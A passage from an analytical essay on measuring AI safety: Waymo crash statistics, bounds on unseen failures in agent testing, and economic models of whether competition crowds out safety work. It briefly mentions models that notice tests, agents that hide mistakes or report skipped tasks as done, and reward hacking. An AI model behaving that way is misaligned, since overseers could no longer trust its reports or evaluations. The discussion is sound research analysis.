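It can also miss a collision. In October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which describes the crash, reviewed 78 serious crashes from August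 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place. Such stops can cause crashes between other vehicles, which the comparison leaves out, so it is weakest on the type of mistake Waymo seems to make most.

More counting could address most of these objections. Regulators could require companies to report when their cars pass school buses or block fire engines, and researchers could calculate separate rates for each type of road if they had the mileage. Critics have shown that "95% fewer" describes a narrower category than "95% safer" would, but they haven't given much reason to think that Waymo's cars injure people as often as human drivers do on the streets where both drive.

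### Deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

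The distance was hard to cover mainly because fleets were small. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover it, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse, would take about 11 billion miles of driving.

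Waymo has now driven almost exactly 275 million miles, but Zipper reports two fatal crashes in the first 127 million. He says Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a multi-car wreck in San Francisco, which NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In the other, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the impact threw him into the path of another car. RAND's calculation includes crashes regardless of fault, because the human death rate also includes crashes that a driver could not have prevented. With two deaths, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 578 million miles, provided nobody else dies before Waymo reaches it.

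Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles by two, the number of fatal crashes involving a Waymo, and found a worse record than American drivers' average of about 80 million miles per death. But this compares crashes involving a Waymo with deaths across all vehicles' miles, which is close to the mistake of comparing crashed vehicles with crashes. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a better comparison. In the cities they studied, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles.

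By this measure, Waymo looks slightly better than human drivers instead of slightly worse, and the required distance with two fatal crashes falls to about 286 million miles. But the human figure includes motorcycles and lorries, so the comparison probably makes Waymo look better than it should. With so few deaths, the choice of measure can reverse the result, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

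Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and reports them only in combination with serious injuries. The combined figure doesn't show whether deaths have fallen. Both fatal crashes appear to meet Waymo's counting rules, and if so, they are two of its roughly three crashes with "serious injury or worse". The 95% reduction would then come mostly from fewer nonfatal injuries, and it would be wrong to assume that deaths had fallen by as much.

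Some indirect evidence favours Waymo. Its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran these simulations itself, and because they recreate crashes that humans caused, they can't reveal new kinds of crash that software might cause.

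Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about two billion miles. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace it would reach two billion in a little over eight years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

An AI agent that writes software or handles email can fail in ways its developer has never imagined, so its testers, unlike car testers, may not know which failures to count. Statisticians have a partial solution, which began as a way to estimate how many species a naturalist has yet to see.

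The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. It is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and finds 40 types of failure, 12 of which appeared only once, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. This is because any of the 10,000 tests could have come last, and the last test would have revealed a new type only if that type appeared nowhere else in the results, which is true of 12 tests.

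The estimate is unreliable if a developer keeps checking it and stops testing when it looks low, because random variation will eventually produce a low figure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* by imagining a gambler who bets that new types of failure turn up less often than some rate *u*. Each test without a new type adds a little to the gambler's money, and each new type costs a lot. If new types turned up at least as often as *u*, the bets would be unfavourable, and the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. If the gambler does reach that amount, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below *u*, and can stop testing whenever it likes.

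Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real sessions with coding agents. It gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing bound, even one not corrected for repeated checking. They also extended it to two of the practical problems that weaken the simple 3/*n* bound: tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use in a known way, and cheap automated judges that people check only some of the time.

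The method's biggest limitation is that it ignores severity, because it records only whether each result is a failure. Suppose it shows that at most one session in 10,000 will contain a failure of a new type. An agent that runs ten million sessions a day could produce up to 1,000 such failures on its first day. If each wastes $10 of somebody's time, 1,000 of them cost $10,000. If one in every 1,000 also destroys a database worth $10 million, the expected cost is over $10 million. The bound is the same in both cases because it covers only *p* in the engineers' definition of risk, not *s*.

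A developer could count only severe failures, but these are rarer, so an acceptable limit would have to be far lower and the number of tests far higher. It could also restrict what the agent can access, which caps *s*. Attackers and test awareness undermine the method just as they do the 3/*n* bound.

A developer can try to describe the real conditions of use on a railway or a road. Wiesbrock proposes describing the whole environment of an automated train, including weather, signals and level crossings, with a probability for each feature, and drawing tests from that description. People use chatbots in too many ways for such a description, but developers can replay past conversations instead.

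Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour by extrapolating from the most dangerous requests in a small test set. Forecasts like these estimate how often a model will do something the developer has already named, such as giving instructions for making a particular chemical weapon. The developer accounts for severity by choosing which behaviours to forecast. The bound on unseen failures also covers behaviour that nobody has named, but it treats all failures as equally bad. A developer that uses both methods could still miss a rare, catastrophic failure that nobody thought to look for.

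### Which AI systems resemble cars

Measurement worked for driverless cars because they repeat much the same task over millions of miles, crashes are easy to count, police records show how often human drivers crash, and the law requires companies to report crashes. But the law doesn't require them to report miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of the companies in that study, only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the rest.

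There are more than enough chatbot conversations to estimate how often bad advice causes harm, but the harm is difficult to count because nothing in the conversation marks it, as an airbag deployment marks a car crash. It is also hard to choose a human baseline, because some people consult a chatbot instead of a doctor and others consult it instead of nobody, and the same advice could harm the first group while helping the second. A randomised trial could measure these effects for one kind of advice at a time, at some expense. Developers have no general duty to report everyday harm.

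Agents are more like cars, because they leave logs and a deleted database or an unauthorised payment is fairly easy to recognise. Counting such events in real use also avoids much of the problem of test awareness, since there is no test for the agent to notice, though the count would be too low if an agent hid its mistakes. The unit of exposure is less clear than it is for cars. Miles on the same street are roughly alike, but an agent might correct a spelling mistake in one session and have access to a company's bank account in the next. A human baseline is also hard to find, because employers seldom publish how often their staff make comparable errors. European and Californian rules require developers to report some serious incidents, but these reports don't give an incident rate without the number of sessions.

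Waymo's record also depended on each crash harming only a few people. A city can let the cars drive, count the injuries and withdraw permission if there are too many. Nobody can learn the rate of catastrophic misuse that way, and a legal duty to report would apply only after the disaster.

The nuclear engineers' method is more promising here, because they developed it for accidents that had hardly ever happened. To carry out an attack with a biological weapon, somebody has to want to do it, get past the model's safeguards, receive help that makes a real difference, obtain the materials and succeed. Developers can measure how often safeguards fail, and experiments can give some indication of how much the model helps, but there are no good figures for how many people would try. Unlike a faulty pump, an attacker can also keep looking for a way through. If somebody tries 100 times, a safeguard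 that stops 99% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of letting at least one through.

A developer can still measure improvement without knowing the total risk. If a new safeguard makes a determined attacker ten times less likely to succeed at one step, and nothing else in the chain changes, the total risk falls tenfold whatever the unknown numbers are. To check this, the developer has to test against attackers who keep adapting and consider whether they would switch to another company's model.

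## The case that competition pushes out safety work nobody can measure

Even a developer with good safety tests will have some safety work whose benefits it can't measure. It has to decide how much computing, time and staff attention to give that work while customers pay for results they can see. Economists have studied the same decision in schools, building firms and fast-food chains. Their theory explains how a company that cares about safety could still put less into it as the rewards for speed grow, and when this would not happen.

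### Two tasks, only one of them measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

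Earlier theories mostly treated work as a single quantity, so a larger reward produced more of it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Rewarding a measured task makes the worker try harder overall, but also shifts attention towards that task. The shift depends on whether doing more of one task makes further work on the other harder, in which case the tasks are substitutes, or easier, in which case they are complements.

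Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory allows for people who do more than they are paid for. They suppose that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking without any bonus, and that workers may enjoy their jobs up to a point. They then examine how conscientious people respond when the reward for one part of their work rises.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a developer puts effort *e*₁ into speed, meaning getting capable products out quickly, and effort *e*₂ into safety. The market pays *b* for each unit of speed and nothing for safety, but the developer cares about safety with weight *m*. Its effort costs

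½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *k*·*e*₁·*e*₂

where *k* lies between −1 and 1 and describes how the two tasks interact. The developer does best by adding effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives *b* = *e*₁ + *k*·*e*₂ and *m* = *e*₂ + *k*·*e*₁. Solving the two equations for safety effort gives

*e*₂ = (*m* − *k*·*b*) / (1 − *k*²)

or zero if that is negative.

With *k* = 0.5, *m* = 0.6 and a market reward for speed of 0.6, the developer puts 0.4 into safety and 0.4 into speed. If the reward rises to 1.0, safety effort falls to 0.13, and at 1.2 it reaches zero, even though the developer cares about safety as much as before. Total effort has meanwhile risen from 0.8 to 1.2, so outsiders would see a company working harder.

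The result changes completely with *k*, as the table of safety effort shows:

| Interaction between the tasks | *b* = 0.6 | *b* = 1.0 | *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (*k* = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Independent (*k* = 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Complements (*k* = −0.5) | 1.20 | 1.47 | 1.60 |

When *k* is zero, a larger reward for speed does not crowd out safety effort. When it is negative, a larger reward for speed increases safety effort, because work on one task makes the other easier. People who say that competition crowds out safety therefore assume that *k* is positive, while people who say that safety and capability advance together assume that it is negative. Both groups could agree that nobody can measure safety and that companies respond to rewards.

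In the illustration, safety effort disappears once the reward for speed reaches *m*/*k*, so the larger *k* is, the smaller the reward needed. The threshold is 2.4 when *k* is 0.25, 1.2 when *k* is 0.5, and 0.67 when *k* is 0.9. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case in which an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. A worker with no reason to prefer either task will then split the time however the employer asks, but will put all their effort into one task if it carries even a small bonus.

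### Paying less for speed

If an employer can't reward the unmeasured task, it can still make that task more attractive by paying less for the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is often the best policy, and that it explains why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. In their example, a homeowner could easily offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, but the builder might then neglect courtesy, advice and attention to detail. If those qualities are essential to the job and compete directly with speed for the builder's attention, the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee.

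Suppose, in the illustration, that the developer's owners can measure speed exactly, and that each unit of speed is worth *v*₁ to them and each unit of safety *v*₂. By the same reasoning, the best reward for speed is *v*₁ − *k*·*v*₂, as long as the staff do some of both. If speed and safety are each worth 1 and *k* is 0.5, the owners should pay 0.5 for speed instead of its full value of 1, which raises safety effort from 0.13 to 0.47.

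But speed falls from 0.93 to 0.27. A company without rivals might accept that, but one with rivals has to sell its product beside one that came out sooner, to customers who can see the difference in speed but not in safety. Its owners can change how they pay their staff, but not how much customers will pay for the better product this month. In effect, the whole company is the worker in this theory, and the market sets *b*. Even if all the competitors would gain from a lower *b*, none could lower it alone.

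Competition for staff makes it harder still to choose weaker rewards. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) presents a theory in which employers competing for talented people offer more and more performance pay, which draws effort away from risk management, long-term investment and cooperation. An employer that offers a flatter salary risks losing its most productive staff to one that doesn't. In this model, the resulting loss can be larger than the loss from having a single powerful employer, which tends to make rewards too weak. Total welfare first rises and then falls as employers compete harder, so not all competition is harmful. A cap on bonuses can help, although it may distort behaviour in other ways.

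Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, a remedy that a company can adopt alone. The employer gives easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak rewards. The second person then has little financial reason to neglect the hard-to-measure work. For an AI developer, this supports having a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on release dates.

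Dividing the work between two teams protects the safety team's attention but not its resources. Someone above both teams still decides how much computing power each gets and whether to delay a launch when the safety team asks, and that person has a commercial incentive to move fast. Some work also can't be divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a production worker may always be able to trade care for speed within a single task, and an engineer who trains a model can probably do the same.

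### A race between two companies

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe how one worker divides effort, so their theory explains little about how rivals affect each other. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when two competing companies would release a technology that might be unsafe.

Each company can release its technology in the first of two periods, or test it in the first and decide in the second whether to release it. Release reveals whether the technology is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe, and the company pays for part of the damage and withdraws the product before the second period. Testing is less informative because it detects an unsafe technology only some of the time, though it never mistakes a safe one for an unsafe one. If only one company releases in the first period, it keeps more than half the market when its rival releases later.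 Many AI systems rely on similar methods, so the two technologies may share flaws, and each company can learn something about its own product from the other's experience.

Choi and colleagues compare what the companies do when each decides alone with what would earn them the most together, and find three possible outcomes. In a race to the bottom, both release early although they would earn more together by waiting. In the opposite case, too few release early, because each company hopes to learn from the other's experience at no risk to itself. In the third, the danger is so high that both wait, as they would have agreed to do.

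The race is easiest to see when testing is perfect, so that nobody learns anything from an early release that a test would not have shown. Suppose each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe one earns 1 per period for a company that has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs that company 4.5 in liability. An untested release therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5). Suppose also that both technologies are safe 72% of the time, that the first to release keeps 70% of the market, and that the two periods count equally. When both companies are in the market from the start, they split profits and liability evenly. By the formulas of Choi and colleagues, each company then expects to earn:

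| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Company releases early | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Whatever its rival does, each company does better by releasing early. So both release early, and each earns 0.39 instead of the 0.44 it would have earned had both waited. The public is worse off because there is now a 28% chance that at least one company releases an unsafe technology, and perfect tests would have caught every unsafe technology.

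The companies in this example can measure safety perfectly, yet they still release too soon because a test result is worth less to them once a rival's product has taken the market. Better measurement alone would not end such a race, so the critics cannot treat evidence that companies are racing as evidence that they race because safety is hard to measure.

Early release becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows. In the example, the first company gains an extra 20% of the market in the 72% of cases where both technologies are safe. This advantage is worth 0.144, more than the expected loss of 0.1. If the first company kept only 55% of the market, the advantage would be worth 0.036 and both companies would wait.

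At 60%, a company prefers to wait if it expects its rival to wait, and to release if it expects its rival to release, partly because the two would then share the first period's losses. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and find that it greatly widens the range of conditions in which companies release too early. A credible promise to wait could stop such a race, because neither company would want to break an agreement that it expected the other to keep, whereas at 70% each would gain by breaking it.

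Similar technologies also make a race more likely. If one company's technology is safe, a similar one probably is too, so the companies are more likely to compete for the same customers, which is when being first is an advantage. If the first company keeps 65% of the market, its advantage is worth 0.096 when the two risks are unrelated and 0.12 when they are identical. Only the second figure exceeds the expected loss of 0.1.

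A higher chance of danger makes a race less likely. Choi and colleagues work out the general case, with imperfect tests, for companies whose liability equals their profit. If the first company keeps 80% of the market, a race can occur when the chance that the technology is unsafe is between 50% and about 62%. Between about 62% and 73%, the likely fault is too little early release, and above that neither fault occurs. Below 50%, the companies would release at once even if they were coordinating. These percentages are high because liability is low in this case. More accurate tests don't consistently make either fault more or less likely, and both are usually most likely when accuracy is intermediate.

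"Too little" here means too little for the companies' joint profit. If a catastrophe would harm the public enough and the two periods count about equally, society does best when nobody releases in the first period. In that case, two companies that each wait for the other to release first may be doing what everyone else would want.

How well this describes AI depends mainly on whether an early release brings a lasting advantage. Choi and colleagues give three reasons to expect that it does: users' requests and corrections help a company improve its product, a good internal model helps it build the next one, and customers who have built their work around one assistant find it hard to switch. They acknowledge research suggesting that the first effect is weak where rivals can get the same data or where learning soon levels off. Anthropic's reliance on large customers without long-term contracts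 suggests that some buyers can leave quickly. If they can, releasing first matters less than having the best product at any given moment. Companies would then have less reason to race to release, but they would still face strong pressure to keep improving what customers notice.

The theory also leaves out the decision that concerns critics most, which is how companies divide their resources between performance and safety. It holds the quality of testing fixed, and companies choose only when to release. Choi and colleagues say that adding this decision would be a natural next step. Until somebody does that, their results support the claim that competition can shorten testing, but don't directly support the claim that it shrinks safety research. The theory also assumes that a company can withdraw a dangerous product before it does further damage. If withdrawal were impossible, the information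 from an early release would come too late to be useful.

### How much a company should pay for harm

Choi and colleagues derive a rule for how much of the damage a company should pay for. If a safe technology brings the company a profit of 1 and consumers a benefit of *C*, and an unsafe one does total damage *D*, the company's liability *L* should be

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

If consumers gain as much as the company does, so that *C* is 1, and the damage would be 10, the company should pay 5. It receives half the benefit of a safe technology, so bearing half the damage would make it weigh risks as society does.

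With a single chance to release and no testing, a company facing a liability of 5 would release a technology only if the probability of disaster were below one in six, which is also where society breaks even. If it had to pay the full 10, it would hold back any technology riskier than one in 11, including some whose benefits outweigh their risks. If it paid only 1, it would accept any risk below one in two.

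The rule may seem lenient to a company that has caused a disaster, but it assumes the company can't collect the consumers' share of the benefit. It also requires a court to estimate that benefit, which is hard for a technology with so many uses. The right payment rises in proportion to the damage, so for a large enough catastrophe it would exceed everything the company owns.

Even the correct payment doesn't stop a race, because it aligns the companies' joint interests with society's but still lets each gain at the other's expense. In the earlier example, raising liability from 4.5 to 5 doubles the expected loss from an untested release to 0.2. If the first company keeps 80% of the market, its advantage is worth 0.216, more than the expected loss, so both still release early. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend policies, such as public support for open models and academic research,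 to reduce the first-mover advantage and the similarity between systems. They suspect that governments have limited influence over either, and think direct regulation of risky releases may be justified.

Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse of open models is harder to prevent and trace because people can copy and modify the models outside the developer's control. A policy that slows the race between developers by encouraging open models could therefore make some of the resulting systems harder to supervise.

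### How much direct evidence there is

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats weak incentives for safety as a market failure, in which companies pursuing their own interests produce a poor result for society. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. The report bases this general point on research into pollution, tobacco and short-term thinking in finance.

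In their account, competition between countries, as well as between companies, makes the problem worse. A government may hesitate to require safety measures that would slow its own developers, particularly if it thinks other countries are not requiring them.

Their claim that careful companies "may face competitive disadvantages" is cautious because the evidence they cite is mostly theoretical. They cite Han and colleagues' mathematical model of an idealised AI race, and a review by Delaney, Guest and Williams of safety research at AI companies, which also analyses the companies' incentives. These works give reasons to expect crowding out, but they don't measure how much safety work a company gave up because a rival was catching up.

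To measure how competition affects safety work, researchers would need to compare a company's safety spending, or the length of its tests, before and after a rival's release. They would also have to separate the effect of competition from other changes, including changes in how dangerous the models are. Companies seldom publish these figures. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but that figure covers only one week, so it can't show whether the share rises or falls under pressure.

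Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on the other side either. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these work over the long term, partly because there is too little reporting and monitoring of incidents. The lack of evidence doesn't show that competition is harmless, because if safety work is hard to measure, researchers could easily miss a decline in its quality.

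Holmstrom and Milgrom had somewhat better evidence for their theory in other industries. Electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents on commission, when it was hard to measure what each person had sold. Fast-food chains typically gave the managers of their own restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales. Both patterns fit the theory, but they show only that companies design jobs as if they feared crowding out, not how much crowding out occurs when companies don't design jobs this way.

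### Whether AI developers fit the theory

One objection is that AI developers, unlike employees on piece rates, have no contract that rewards speed and ignores safety. A company can also influence what its customers pay for, which a factory worker can't, and it might persuade them to value a safety record. In some economic models, competition raises investment in safety because buyers reward it. In the illustration, such customers add to *m*, and safety becomes a task that someone pays for.

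Holmstrom and Milgrom also distinguish employees from owners, and they use the difference to explain the fast-food pattern. A manager on a large sales bonus might let the restaurant's reputation decline, because the chain bears the loss. A franchisee can safely have a strong incentive to sell, because neglect would reduce the value of something the franchisee owns. An AI developer resembles the franchisee where its own reputation and future sales are at stake. The theory therefore gives much less reason to expect neglect of failures that customers would notice and blame on the company.

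Harm to outsiders is different because a developer doesn't own the hospital whose computers an attacker might disable with its model's help, or the companies whose systems its agents might break into. In those cases, the developer is closer to the worker on piece rates who damages somebody else's machine by running it too fast.

The theory may fit AI systems better than it fits the companies that train them, because training uses explicit rewards. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the theory to show that a model trained this way will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover.

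Another objection is that the people who run AI companies may value safety for its own sake. The theory allows for this, but whether it is enough to maintain safety effort depends on how much they value it. In the illustration, if the reward for speed doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, the developer has to raise its concern for safety, *m*, from 0.6 to 0.9 to keep safety effort at 0.4. Concern therefore has to rise with the pressure to keep safety effort from falling. Some developers have delayed models to their own disadvantage, which is consistent with rising concern, though it is harder to rule out other motives.

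Leaders also need investors and staff who will let them act on their concern. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form intended to keep short-term profit from overriding its mission. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, a share listing would test that arrangement because the company would probably have to choose between putting shareholders' interests first and giving some shares more votes than others. Choi and colleagues quote safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who wrote on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". One resignation letter is weak evidence about a whole company, but it describes the situation in the illustration, where pressure changes what people do even though they still care.

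The illustration has only one developer, so it leaves out a selection effect. If companies lose market share by being careful, they will have less money for the next round of training, and the industry will come to consist of less careful companies even if no individual leader becomes less careful. Leaders who foresee this may decide to keep pace so that a worse company doesn't take their place. Even if their reasoning is sincere, it leads to the behaviour that the critics predict.

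Much then depends on whether *k* is positive, and that probably varies with the kind of safety work. OpenAI's head of safety systems spoke of a trade-off in "anything regarding safety and alignment", and the company can't train models with the computing it uses to monitor them. Spending a month testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon also delays a release by a month, and the results do little for an ordinary customer. *k* is likely positive for such work, at least in the short run. Over several years a growing company can buy more computing and hire more people, so the tasks compete less directly, although time before a launch remains scarce.

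Work on honesty and reliability looks more like a complement to commercial work. If engineers find out why an agent reports finishing a task that it skipped, they can make it both safer and more useful, and may learn something that helps them train the next one. Customers also tend to notice reliability, but they rarely notice whether a company has tested thoroughly for misuse by other people. Misuse testing is therefore harder to reward and more likely to compete for computers and staff with work that speeds up development.

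## The case that the market pays for safety

People who doubt that competition crowds out safety usually start by arguing that buyers want safe products. A bank that puts an AI assistant on its website doesn't want it to insult customers, invent the terms of a loan or reveal somebody's account details. It will pay more for a model that avoids these mistakes, and it can complain, leave or sue if the model makes them. On this view, much safety work is ordinary product quality, and a developer that skimped on it would lose sales just as it would if its software kept crashing.

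### A safety method that helped to sell models

Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which teaches it a lot but doesn't make it good at following instructions. People then compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices and use its predictions to reward the first. Alignment researchers developed the method because nobody could write a formula for what people want, and comparisons let them train a model without one. This training also made models more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that alignment has reduced harmful and biased outputs and was instrumental in the commercial use of language models.

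They also write that training models to refuse misuse has proved extremely brittle. They blame this on models' lack of context, not developers' lack of effort, but one would also expect brittleness if developers worked hardest on what customers notice, which rarely includes protection against misuse by other people. Human feedback can make some problems worse, because people may prefer an answer that flatters them or is convincing but wrong.

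Driverless cars are the other main example. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and think that safety helped to cause Waymo's success. Waymo expanded cautiously, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor left the case of Tesla open. Critics often accuse it of using its customers as testers, and it faced lawsuits and official scrutiny.

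Four companies are too few to settle that, and Waymo had a rich parent company that could afford to wait. Cruise fell behind largely because officials took away its licence, so its case is better evidence for regulation than for customer pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor would largely accept this reading. They describe races to the bottom on safety in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and the garment industry, and say these races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. In their view, transport companies suffer for their failures because people can easily tell who caused a crash.

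Buyers don't always pay for safety even when they are the ones at risk. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only about 2% of buyers took it.

### Who bears the cost of a model's errors

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published in October, works out how much safety such a market would pay for. In this mathematical model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost through fines or a damaged reputation. The agency's cost for each unit it sells is

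*a* + *b* / *n*^β

where *n* is the amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with perfect training, *b* is the size of the avoidable cost before any extra training, and β describes how quickly that cost falls. If β is 0.5, four times the data halves the avoidable part. If β is 0.25, halving it takes sixteen times the data.

Each halving therefore costs more than the last and saves less. Suppose that an agency has trained its chatbot on 10,000 examples, that errors will still cost it $100,000 over the chatbot's life, and that each further example costs $1. With β at 0.5, going up to 40,000 examples costs $30,000 and saves $50,000. Going on to 160,000 costs another $120,000 and saves only $25,000. The agency's total cost is lowest if it stops at about 29,000 examples, when errors still cost it about $58,000. That calculation leaves out any harm from errors that the agency doesn't pay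 for. If fines doubled what each error costs the agency, it would use 59% more data and make 21% fewer avoidable errors.

Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. The agency gains from those customers but the industry as a whole does not, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Tsoy measures the similarity of the agencies' services from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). By Tsoy's formulas, with β at 0.5, five agencies with a similarity of 0.8 would each use about 2.4 times as much safety data as would maximise industry profit, and two agencies with a similarity of 0.5 would each use 1.2 times as much.

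Industry profit is a low bar, however. Tsoy also calculates the level of investment that is best for companies and consumers together, counting consumers' gains from the service but not the harm they suffer from errors. Two agencies always invest less than this, and three invest more only if their similarity is above about 0.78.

More competitors do not always mean more safety. At a similarity of 0.8, going from two agencies to five reduces each one's safety data by about 26%, because each agency sells less and so gains less from lowering its costs. With enough agencies, the provider may take over the training, since one improvement to its model benefits all of them.

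The provider may invest too little in safety. In Tsoy's main version, it bears none of the cost of errors and gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model. It has to bargain over that fee with each agency, so it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a subscription and captures half the benefit, and that 10,000 of its general examples do as much good as 100 of an agency's own. It will then do a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. As long as the agencies still do some training themselves, they make up the difference, which duplicates work but doesn't make the product less safe. The product can become less safe if they leave all the training to the provider.

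Tsoy limits the theory to lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows, and excludes catastrophes. The theory also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, which removes most of the conflict in Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model. It leaves out the choice between another month of tests and an earlier launch, because its providers gain nothing by being first.

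The competition that raises safety is also between travel agencies, while the critics worry about competition between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In an appendix, Tsoy adds rival providers to the model and finds that they lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, if switching is costly for agencies. That is mildly reassuring about everyday errors. The theory gives a good reason to expect developers to work on mistakes that cost their business customers money, but it can't show that developers will resist pressure to release early.

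### The safety that is left over

A critic of Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that competition doesn't always lead companies to cut corners, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby products. Dafoe replied that they meant different things by safety. The critic meant the safety of a customer choosing a product, while Dafoe meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world. He suggested that in this debate "safety" should mean what remains neglected after taking out everything that helps performance.

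Under that definition, most of what human feedback achieved would count as performance, and so would most of the training in Tsoy's theory. Taken literally, the definition also makes the critics right whatever happens, because if safety means the part that companies neglect, nobody could find a competitive company that didn't neglect it.

Dafoe also describes it as the part of safety that isn't an input to performance, which leaves open whether companies do it. Researchers could decide in advance which work does nothing to win customers, such as testing whether a model would help somebody poison a water supply, and then measure how much of it companies do. Companies might do plenty, because their leaders believe in it or because the law requires it. Optimists also need a definition that leaves the question open, because if they count only what customers reward as safety, the market pays for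 safety by definition.

Dafoe's account of competitive pressure makes the crowding-out claim easier to test. He describes pressure as how much a company's chance of winning rises with each extra unit it invests in winning. Pressure is low if luck decides the contest, or if a company is so far ahead or behind that its effort makes little difference. It can be high when rivals are level. If the crowding-out claim is right, safety work that doesn't help performance should shrink when a rival catches up and recover when a company pulls well ahead. It would be evidence against the claim if companies kept up that work through close races.

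What counts as performance changes over time. An agent that misreports its own work is mainly a research problem while people are experimenting with agents, but it becomes a commercial problem once businesses rely on them. The law can also turn a safety problem into a commercial one by making a company pay for harm to outsiders, even if its customers would have ignored that harm.

The critic thought such harm was the whole problem, and that safety would not be a big concern if advanced AI endangered only its developers and their customers. Dafoe agreed that such harm could make a race much worse but thought a race could be destructive without it. He compared a race to an auction in which even the losers have to pay their bids, so bidders can waste a great deal of money trying to outdo each other even though nobody else is at risk. Choi and colleagues' theory supports Dafoe on this point,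 because companies in it can still release too early even when they pay the right amount for the harm they cause.

### Cheaper safety and larger sacrifices

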